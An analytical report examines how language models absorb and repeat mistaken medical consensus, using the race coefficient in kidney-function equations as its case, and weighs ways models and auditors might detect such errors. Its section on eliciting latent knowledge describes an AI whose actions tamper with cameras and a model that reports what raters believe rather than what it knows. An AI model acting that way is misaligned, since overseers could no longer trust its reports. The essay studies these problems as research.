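Developers already train models to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether models that resist users also resist sources. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that endorsed a wrong answer. The note attributed the answer either to "the verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it.

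The table shows how often the source's note made a model change an answer it had got right without the note. The last column compares how much each of the two notes raised the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers reversed by the source | Effect of the user's claim, relative to the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | about equal |
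| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 almost completely ignored the user's claimed expertise but often followed the source. Gemini-3.1-Pro followed neither, so a capable model does not have to defer to the source. Only the five open-weight models were tested on how the note was worded. A "verified" note reversed the most answers, and a hedged note reversed the fewest.

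"Pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", so part of the difference could come from the wording. To address this, Kumar and Chopra gave three models prompts that named either the user or a verified expert source as the speaker, then quoted the same claim. The expert source was still more persuasive, by 20 to 50 percentage points.

They then examined how the models process the two kinds of endorsement. For each kind, they recorded a model's internal activity with and without the note and took the average difference, which they call a direction. To remove a direction, they deleted that component from the model's activity while it answered. The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with the wrong answer after each removal.

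| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most deference to sources in place in all three models. The separation is less clean in reverse, because removing OLMo-3.1's source direction reduced its agreement with users as much as removing its user direction did. The two directions are also nearly the same geometrically, so a small difference between them must have a large effect. In the other two open-weight models, the method either could not separate the causes or did not work reliably.

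These results suggest that a developer could train a model to resist pressure from users and still leave it too likely to accept errors in documents. But the experiments used trivia with known answers, and a clinical guideline is a much better reason to change an answer than an unexplained note. Kumar and Chopra also did not test whether the models could still learn from correct sources after the removal. An intervention that made models ignore good guidelines as well as bad ones would do more harm than good.

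Source labels also affect responses in more natural conversations. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a test of seven models in five languages, in which students and professors asked for reading on a false statement. Models objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. They pushed back in 65.3% of all responses, but 29.4% of all responses mixed objections with praise or agreement. A medical student who had read about the race coefficient in a textbook might therefore get a list of supporting articles with only a mild reservation or none.

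### How can post-training reward deference?

Post-training could make models more deferential if the people who judge their answers reward agreement with accepted opinion. Kaul and Khurshid (*Position*, 2026) criticize medical AI for using expert opinion as the correct answer when data on patient outcomes would be better. In one well-known evaluation, researchers asked clinicians which of two answers "better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community". A clinician who thought the consensus was wrong would still have had to choose the answer that agreed with it.

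That question came from an evaluation, which is separate from training. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If medical raters prefer answers that match the consensus, training will favour those answers. We can only infer that developers ask their raters this question, but an evaluation can also shape a model if developers use it to decide which version to release.

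Models can also absorb errors from medical exams. Most of the medical language models that Kaul and Khurshid reviewed were trained on question sets that include medical exam questions. Examiners need answers they can defend, so their answer keys probably follow guidelines and textbooks. In 2015, the answer key for a question about a Black patient's eGFR would very likely have given the race-adjusted value. However, Kaul and Khurshid did not compare answer keys with guidelines, so it is uncertain how closely the two match.

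The evidence is more direct for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. The best-known medical set is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, which contains 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It has 48,562 criteria, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones an answer meets.

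A 2019 rubric for grading answers about a Black patient's kidney function might give 5 points for reporting the race-adjusted eGFR and 3 for mentioning the limits of creatinine, and subtract 4 for contradicting the national guideline. An answer that follows the guideline and mentions the limits would get 8 points. An answer that mentions the limits but rejects the race coefficient, because nobody had shown that it suited this patient, would get −1. A model trained with these points as its reward would learn to give the first answer.

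Researchers already use physicians' rubrics as rewards when training models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training four Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with a larger model as the grader. *MetaRubric* (2026) also started its training from HealthBench's official criteria and point values. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics that physicians had edited produced better models than unedited drafts, with the largest gains on HealthBench. These results show that physicians' criteria can shape a model's answers. It is still an inference that the leading commercial models learned from similar rubrics and that this made them more deferential.

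Physicians who write rubrics may be repeating guidelines rather than recording their own judgement. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 conversations between clinicians and models, and traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In practice, large studies find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that experts grading an abstract case may fall back on official documents and leave out what they have learned from patients.

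This comparison is suggestive but inexact. A criterion can match a guideline because both are right, and doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because they forget or lack time, as well as out of good judgement. Still, if most criteria come from guidelines, the 262 physicians provide far fewer than 262 independent opinions.

Agreement between graders has the same weakness. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate in 5,105 cases. The clinicians disagreed with each other in about a quarter of cases, and all three graders agreed in 66.2%. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be between 66.2% and 100%, depending on who was right in the remaining cases. Even the lower figure assumes that the three were right whenever they agreed. If two clinicians and a model had all learned the race coefficient, they could have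 agreed in 2019 that it was correct, and all three would have been wrong.

Critics of HealthBench disagree about whether it relies on guidelines too much or too little. *GAPS* (2025) argues that its rubrics have no formal link to the medical evidence and proposes generating rubrics automatically from authoritative guidelines. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) worry that expert opinion will build regional and personal biases into models, and want to tie rewards to guidelines with version numbers. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated HealthBench into Japanese and found that some of its content did not fit Japanese guidelines or the health system, and that GPT-4.1 lost some points as a result.

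Rewards with version numbers would make outdated advice easier to correct, because developers could find and replace every criterion from a withdrawn guideline. They would also reduce the influence of one physician's odd opinion, but they would make shared errors worse while a guideline is still in force. In 2019, a physician writing a rubric might have questioned the race coefficient, whereas a rubric generated from the guideline would have rewarded its use every time.

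Automatic checks against official documents can fail in a similar way. Kaul and Khurshid describe a woman with repeated inflammation of the pancreas whose symptoms disappeared after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug whose official label does not cover this use. When Kaul and Khurshid asked Google's Gemini to check possible answers against the label, it accepted "ineffective" as correct. When they added the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". One patient is weak evidence that the drug works, but the test shows how a model that could weigh the evidence gave a worse answer because it was instructed to treat one document as the truth.

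### What if experts start learning from models?

Models that absorb errors from experts could also pass them back. Suppose a chatbot drafts a clinical note that explains a Black patient's high creatinine by muscle mass, and a busy doctor signs it. A researcher later finds the same explanation in thousands of notes and publishes a study saying that doctors widely accept it. A guideline committee, perhaps with a chatbot's help, cites the study. A developer then trains the next model on the notes, the study and the guideline.

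Each copy in this loop looks like a new source. In the formula above, *n* rises while *r* moves towards 1, so the apparent support grows without adding real evidence. Nobody appears to have traced such a loop through medicine from beginning to end, so the risk is plausible but undocumented.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies the general problem with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real users. In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly makes a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result. People then update their beliefs, treating the announcement as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns from the inflated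 result.

Whether this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means full trust. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, old confidence returns from each round trip multiplied by:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product of all three numbers is 0.25. Old confidence fades, new measurements come to outweigh it, and the group converges on the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4. Old confidence quadruples on every round trip while new measurements add a fixed amount, so early errors soon outweigh anything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is greater than 1, the group has no chance of converging on the exact truth.

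A group of 100 people would pass this threshold with weights only slightly above 0.1, but the theorem does not establish how far from the truth the group ends up. A group with good early measurements might settle on a value that is nearly right. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee a large product. The result also depends on the assumption that people ignore the AI's dependence on them. A guideline committee that checked where a chatbot's claim came from would avoid counting it twice.

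People in this model start with measurements that are right on average, and the loop creates the lasting error. The race coefficient's error, however, was in the source from the start, so it would have spread without a loop. Feedback could only have made it harder to correct, by adding apparent support each year.

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people with different opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority, which summarized the group's opinions and reported them back. Over repeated rounds, the group's opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. However, the simulated people followed instructions about how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence. Real doctors see patients and read new studies, which might slow or prevent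 the same convergence.

The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing mainly on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from users and then influence them, variety should decline faster after a new model version is released. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three version changes they could test. Results for heavy users were in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

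Overall, the variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People's beliefs also become more alike when they learn the truth about something, so less variety does not necessarily mean more error. The study makes the first half of the loop, in which chatbots narrow what people write about, somewhat more credible, but it does not show that anyone came to believe something false.

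Qiu and colleagues mention that lock-in might occur in science, since authors and reviewers can both use language models. Medicine has some protection because patients' outcomes provide evidence that doesn't come from a model. Kaul and Khurshid want AI to help write clinical guidelines, but they also want developers to train it on records of treatments and outcomes. Such a model could give a guideline committee new evidence, while one trained mainly on earlier guidelines would mostly repeat the committee's own views.

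Deference can also speed up a correction. In September 2021, a model that closely followed the kidney societies' current advice would have switched to the race-free equation immediately, even while old documents still outnumbered new ones. Deference is more dangerous before a correction, when an institution is still wrong and seeks a second opinion. If the kidney task force had consulted ten language models in 2020, and all ten had learned from the existing guidelines, their support for the race coefficient would have added little evidence beyond the guidelines themselves.

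## Could a model detect a mistaken consensus before it is revised?

A language model trained in 2019 could have found good reasons to doubt the race coefficient, because much of the evidence against it was already in print. But its training did little to encourage it to look for that evidence. Imitating many people averages out their individual mistakes but preserves the ones they share, and post-training tends to reward answers that match what the trainers believe. To do better, a model would have to follow up on warning signs that most experts had missed, without also casting doubt on a lot of sound advice.

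### Which mistakes does imitation remove?

A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this with chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from a database of about a billion on the website Lichess. The models saw the moves and the result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the rules or the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000 and another from players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of roughly 1,500.

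The models surpassed the human players they learned from only when a setting called temperature was low. Temperature controls how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software plays each move as often as the model predicts a human would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

If *k* experts contribute equally to the data, a model that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their habits:

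f(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] ÷ *k*

Here f₁(y|x) is the probability that the first expert plays move *y* in position *x*. Software that chooses moves according to the average of the experts' probabilities gets the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If it always picks the most probable move instead, its choice is in effect a vote among the experts.

Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 are split evenly among six different blunders. Copying a random player gives the best move 40% of the time, while choosing the most popular move gives it every time. Now suppose 55 players make the same blunder and 45 find the best move. Choosing the most popular move is now wrong every time, which is worse than copying a random player, who would be right 45% of the time.

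Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at low temperature outperforms the best expert it learned from in two situations. In one, a single expert plays perfectly apart from occasional random moves. In the other, each expert plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest. Both proofs assume that mistakes are spread evenly over the possible moves, so they don't cover a mistake that experts share.

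A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups, and suggest that this is why the model failed. They argue that a 1,000 player resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since their measure covers only common positions, mostly openings, and stronger players may also vary less because more of them find the right move.

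In 2019 the race coefficient was like the trap, since most documents that gave a kidney equation included it. Taking the majority view of those documents could only confirm the coefficient, just as averaging estimates cannot remove an error they share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their result as "just denoising of errors" and saying it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

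In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts to study two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever source is good at the task in hand. In skill generalization, it goes beyond what any single source could do. Skill generalization is the most promising here. Few American kidney specialists had probably read the South African validation studies, the body-composition research and the papers on cystatin C, but a model's training text could have included all three. Documents that contradicted the consensus were outnumbered, so the model would have had to reason from them instead of following the majority.

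### Would a model report its doubts?

Even a model that had put this evidence together might have kept recommending the coefficient. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The AI may represent the tampering internally, because it needs to do so to predict the footage. The problem is how to train it to tell people about the tampering.

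Suppose people train such an AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers they think are right. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, says the AI could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person who saw the same footage would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right, so training on those cases cannot determine which one the AI learns. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for general readers, points out that even training on an answer key without mistakes does not favor the truth over the questioner's opinion.

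A mistaken consensus makes the problem worse because it puts errors in the answer key. Suppose raters grade 1,000 medical answers and share a false belief that affects 20 of them. A model that reports its own conclusions, all of them correct, would score 980, while one that reports what the raters believe would score 1,000. Training would therefore push slightly towards the second model.

The kidney case is easier than the camera case in one respect. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Doctors and language models already share the terms "GFR" and "creatinine", so a model that represented the coefficient as possibly wrong could at least have reported this in words doctors understand.

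One entry in the organization's prize contest suggests a practical test. It describes two worlds: in one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it still there. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds because the footage is identical, so the entry proposes rewarding models whose answers depend on what happened. An auditor could run a similar test on medical guidance by giving a model the same guideline twice, once with a study in which the equation was accurate in South Africans and once with a study in which it was 13 points too high. If the model's advice for a patient in Johannesburg stays the same, it is probably repeating the guideline.

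This test covers only evidence in the prompt. What a model absorbed in pretraining is much harder to vary, and nobody seems to have examined a model's internals for signs of doubt about race adjustment that its answers left out. There may be no such signs to find, because the model may never have connected the relevant studies.

### Can a strong model outgrow weak supervisors?

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave a more hopeful answer in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong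 model would get 90% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 80% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

The strong model can do this because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, and a supervisor's erratic mistakes are hard to learn. A mistake that follows a simple rule is easier to learn. Multiplying by 1.159 when a patient is recorded as Black is a very simple rule, so a strong model would probably learn it along with everything else.

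By 2026, researchers were mainly asking when a student model outperforms the weaker model that taught it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists several existing theories. Some require the student to have greater capacity than its teacher, some rely on methods that discourage it from fitting every detail, and others rely on stopping training before it fully absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper's own focus is the number of examples, and an intermediate number works best. It cites language-model experiments in which adding more of the teacher's answers eventually eliminated the student's advantage. That is discouraging for medicine, where guidelines, exams and records supply a huge number of examples of the official answer.

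*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate predictor to estimate which of the weak model's answers are correct, based on that model's internal activity. The method can run over several generations, with each student teaching a stronger one, and the gains add up. The paper also warns that a teacher's errors pass to the student unless the structure of the data lets the student correct them. Developers have no comparable internal signal from a medical society, so a similar predictor for guidelines would need outside evidence about which recommendations deserve trust.

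The choice of supervisor also matters. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) is about choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them. In the kidney case, a rater who made occasional random errors might have been a better teacher than a more accurate one who applied the race coefficient every time.

### Which warning signs were there?

Counting documents could not have exposed the error, so a model or a human auditor would have needed a different kind of evidence. The table lists seven warning signs and when each became available.

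| Warning sign | First clearly available | In the kidney case |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that end in small studies | 1999 | The MDRD article's own reference list |
| Failure in another population | 2008 | GFR measurements in 100 South Africans |
| A better marker that gives a different answer | 2012 | CKD-EPI's cystatin C equations |
| Local withdrawal | 2017 | Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston |
| An explanation that fails a direct test | 2021 | Body-composition data from the CRIC study |
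| Divergence from measured values at home | 2021 | CKD-EPI's test in 4,050 people |
| A model whose statements and numbers conflict | 2023 or later | Chatbots trained on both old and new text |

Tracing citations would have been the easiest check, and AI agents with access to journals can now do it at scale. The agent follows a claim's citations back until it reaches a measurement, then notes how many people the researchers measured, who they were and whether the study was about the claim at all. For muscle mass, the citations led back to 176 Black subjects, some of them children, and a paper about a different substance. For the coefficient, they led back to 197 patients. The agent would also have to count datasets instead of articles, because the 2009 equation reused the MDRD patients.

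A claim with poor references can still be true, and muscle does seem to explain part of the difference in creatinine. In 1999, the poor references would have justified less confidence in that explanation and a request for better data.

The South African measurements were stronger evidence of an error. Van Deventer and colleagues published them in 2008, a year before the new equation and four years before an international guideline recommended it. In their 100 participants, the coefficient accounted for most of the MDRD equation's error. A study that small might have been a fluke, so the sensible response was to measure more people in more countries. A model could now help by listing the populations to which a guideline applies and searching for a validation study in each. It should also report which populations have none, because for years nobody could have known whether the coefficient suited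 most of the Black patients outside the United States whose results it adjusted.

Cystatin C made it possible to check the race coefficient without measuring GFR. Many patients have had both creatinine and cystatin C tests, so an auditor can estimate each patient's GFR from each test and compare the average gap between the two estimates across groups. If the race coefficient were right, the gap would be about the same in Black patients and everyone else. In CKD-EPI's 2021 data, the 2009 creatinine estimate was too high by 3.7 points in Black participants and the cystatin C estimate by 0.1, a gap of about 3.6. In other participants the gap was about 1.2. The 2.4-point difference is small, but it would show up clearly in hospital records. If the two estimates typically differ by 15 points in an individual, comparing 1,000 Black patients with 1,000 others gives a standard error of about 0.7.

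That check depends on cystatin C being the better marker, which researchers can establish only by measuring GFR. If nobody knows which marker is better, a disagreement between them shows only that at least one estimate is off.

Local withdrawals are easy to search for in hospital policies and laboratory notices. The Boston withdrawal came more than four years before the national recommendation. The reasons a hospital gives matter more than the number of hospitals that withdraw, since hospitals learn from one another and sometimes drop a good rule to save money. Uneven practice can be a similar sign. In 1990, for example, about half of the North American lung laboratories in one survey made no correction for ethnicity.

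As soon as data on muscle mass existed, a model could have used simple arithmetic to show that the reported difference was too small to produce the MDRD equation's coefficient. The direct test, which adjusted for body composition in people with measured GFR, did not come until September 2021, although the CRIC study had begun in 2003. A model can't examine patients, but it can identify an untested explanation and name a dataset that could be used to test it.

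Among Black American participants, the 2009 equation overestimated measured GFR only slightly, which was weak evidence of a mistake. An auditor who considered only accuracy in the United States could reasonably have kept the equation.

Checking a model's predictions against outcomes can reveal more where researchers have large sets of records. Han and colleagues, who recovered the implicit race coefficients of three models, also asked the same models to estimate people's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke from 20 risk factors. They fitted formulas to the answers and applied them to 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study. GPT-4's formula ranked people by risk slightly better than the official American equations did (0.736 against 0.726, where 0.5 is chance), although it had the advantage of using more variables. A model's estimates can therefore contain useful information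 that an official formula leaves out. But GPT-4's formula overestimated the level of risk, predicting an average of 13.7% when only 6.4% of these people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years.

Han and colleagues propose their method as a "red-flag indicator", and it found unexpected results besides those involving race. A higher waist-to-hip ratio raised the estimated heart risk nine times as much in Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in GPT-4, and did not reliably raise it in Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least two of the three models must be wrong about the size of the effect, but comparing models can miss a mistake that all of them have learned.

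A conflict between a model's statements about race and its calculations is probably a late sign of a mistaken consensus. If a model had been trained in 2015, its statements would have supported the race coefficient and its calculations would have used it, so the two would not have conflicted. The conflict appears once part of the training text has changed and the rest has not. Checking for it is therefore more useful for finding models that lag behind a revision than for predicting a revision. It could still give some warning during a dispute, when critics have begun to influence general discussion of a topic but not yet the formulas.

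### How often is established advice wrong?

How much weight an auditor should give a warning sign depends on how common mistakes are. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) were medical reversals, in which better evidence showed that the practice did not work or did harm. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or 13% of the trials.

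These figures differ mainly because they count different things. The 13% is a share of all the trials, including those of new treatments. A similar count for the earlier review gives 11%, or 146 reversals among its 1,344 articles on medical practice. Neither the 13% nor the 40% is the share of all established advice that is wrong. Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, which pushes the 40% up, but many practices have never had a proper trial, and some of those must be wrong too. The race coefficient would not have counted in either review, because nobody tested it in a randomized trial.

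Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 recommendations and flags 70% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for three possible shares of mistaken recommendations.

| Share of advice that is mistaken | Mistaken and flagged | Sound but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 13% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 40% | 280 | 60 | 82% |

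The auditor is equally skilled in every row. Most of its flags are false alarms if one recommendation in ten is mistaken, and nearly all are false alarms if one in fifty is mistaken. A system tested on famous reversals could therefore look excellent and then overwhelm a guideline committee with false alarms.

Requiring a second warning sign helps if it is independent of the first. In the middle row, 49 of the 70 mistaken recommendations and 9 of the 90 sound ones would still be flagged, so 84% of the flags would be correct. However, the auditor would miss 51 of the 100 mistakes, up from 30. If the second sign always accompanies the first, the share of correct flags stays at 44%. "The references are weak" and "the studies are small" often describe the same flaw, while a failed validation abroad and a disagreement with cystatin C come from separate measurements.

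The 70% and 10% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rates for these signs. The list also comes from a known error, so it fits that error well. Plenty of sound recommendations probably rest on small studies too, especially for rare diseases where no large study is possible. The thoracic surgeons' risk calculators might set off a false alarm. They use race, and critics object to them for many of the same reasons as the kidney equation, but the surgeons' society found that removing race would reduce their accuracy too much.

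### Has anyone tested a model's foresight?

The obvious experiment is to take a model whose training data end before a reversal and ask it which recommendations are likely to be overturned. Nobody appears to have published such a test for medicine. Existing tests of medical reversals measure only whether models can recall changes that have already happened, which does not require foresight.

A fair test would have to mix practices that later failed with similar ones that survived, because otherwise a model that called every practice mistaken would get full marks. The question writers would have to avoid hints from hindsight and confirm that the model had not seen the outcome, which is difficult. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* raises the same difficulty for AI papers. In a discussion of it, one commenter suggests giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking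 for everything it remembers. Testing a model known to predate the paper in the same way would show how much can be guessed.

Researchers also need a measure of success that reflects more than popularity. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* tests whether models can predict which approaches will prove useful, and ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. That may be reasonable for machine learning, but the 2009 kidney equation would have scored very well, since researchers around the world adopted and cited it.

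Tests of research judgement give some indirect evidence. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. The researchers had a model write 135 proposals and recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of these recruits scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one recruit was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five than the other.

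Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60%, so the best of 19 guessers would reach 60% fairly often. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

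Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. Both errors would matter in a model used to audit guidelines, since its verdict should not depend on whether the critical study is listed first or second.

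Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at carrying out tasks apparently does not make a model a good judge of research proposals. A reader of *TASTE* objected that people and models both had too little to work with. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. An agent that spends hours tracing citations might do much better.

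There is also some reason to doubt the human baseline. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The benchmark also treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers, because nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. A low score could mean that a model has poor judgement or that it disagrees with the experts for good reasons. *TASTE* cannot distinguish the two, which it would need to do to show whether a model can detect a mistaken consensus.

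Models do much better when an experiment settles the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human experts' scores with less than half the compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The compute advantage is uncertain (the ratio could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37), but the comparison was demanding because Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem.

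Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If this holds in medicine, a model asked in 2010 to check the race coefficient could have proposed a good test, perhaps using cystatin C or measurements from several African countries. It would have been less likely to pick the coefficient out of thousands of accepted formulas to check.

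## How should models and developers handle guidance that may be wrong?

A language model with reason to doubt official guidance can follow it anyway, report it along with the state of the evidence, or act on its own judgement. Reporting both the guidance and the evidence is usually best, because a doctor or patient can then check the doubtful point. This helps less when nobody can check, or when a model raises so many doubts that people start to ignore them. Developers also have to correct their models after guidance changes, and researchers have tested few methods for doing this.

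### A patient asks in 2018

Suppose it is 2018 and the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4 asks a chatbot like today's whether he can join the transplant list. His record lists him as Black. The official equation puts his eGFR at 21.4, just above the threshold of 20. Without the race coefficient it would be 18.4. The race-free equation does not exist yet.

A model that follows guidance would tell the man that his eGFR is 21.4 and that he does not qualify. His doctor would get the same number and could explain where it came from. But the man would not learn that the answer depends on one disputed term. If his true GFR is already below 20, he loses waiting time. Patients who later received credit for this kind of delay gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time.

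A model that acts on its own judgement might drop the coefficient and tell him that he qualifies, with an eGFR of 18.4. The clinic's computer would still have shown 21.4, and the evidence would not have justified such a confident answer from the model. In one group of Black Americans with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, the estimates were on average 3.1 points too high with the coefficient and 1.7 too low without it. Correcting 21.4 and 18.4 by these averages gives 18.3 and 20.1, on opposite sides of the threshold of 20. The correction is rough, but it suggests that nobody could have told from his creatinine which side he was on.

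A model that reports the evidence would tell him that his official result is 21.4 and that it would be 18.4 without the race term. By 2018 it could have added that the adjustment had failed in South African patients and that a Boston hospital had begun using the lower result for everyone. It could also suggest a cystatin C test. Under the 2012 cystatin C equation, a 60-year-old man's estimated GFR falls below 20 when his cystatin C level rises above about 2.8 milligrams per litre, whatever his race. That estimate can also be wrong, so if it too came out near 20, he could ask the transplant programme to measure his GFR.

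This answer gives him something to do, but he needs a doctor who will order the test and an insurer who will pay for it. For a man who lacks either, the longer answer doesn't change the result, so reporting the evidence probably helps patients with good access to care most.

### When the guidance is right

The same suspicion can be mistaken. Say a Black patient is considering heart surgery. A calculator that includes race predicts a 3% risk of death, a version without race predicts 2%, and records of past operations confirm the 3%. (These figures are invented.)

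A model that follows guidance gives the correct risk, 3%. One that acts on its own judgement, having learned from the kidney reform that race does not belong in medical formulas, gives 2%, and the patient consents to surgery based on a number that is too low. A model that reports the evidence gives 3%, mentions that some critics object to the use of race, and adds that researchers have compared the predictions with actual deaths. The patient then has the right number, though they may still discount it.

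A careful model could tell the two cases apart in advance. Surgeons can check their calculator against the number of patients who die, and those numbers support it. In 2018, GFR measurements from several populations were already evidence against the race coefficient.

Which policy does best overall depends on how often a model's doubts are correct and how much harm its mistakes do. Take the auditor that flagged 160 of 1,000 recommendations, 70 of them correctly and 90 wrongly. Let each correction of mistaken advice bring one unit of benefit, and let each rejection of sound advice cost *h* units. A model that acts on every doubt achieves:

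70 − 90*h*

A model that reports its doubts relies on doctors to check them. If doctors end up acting on 60% of the correct doubts and 10% of the false ones, and each of the 160 checks costs 0.05 units, the result is:

42 − 9*h* − 8

Following guidance every time scores zero, since nothing changes.

| Cost of rejecting sound advice (*h*) | Follow guidance | Report the evidence | Act on own judgement |
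|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 32 | 52 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | −11 | −380 |

With these invented rates, acting alone is best only if a wrong rejection does less than about 0.44 units of harm. If it does five units, as it might with advice about chemotherapy or insulin, even reporting every doubt does more harm than good. A model should therefore need stronger evidence to raise a doubt when acting on that doubt could badly hurt people.

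### Accountability and crank views

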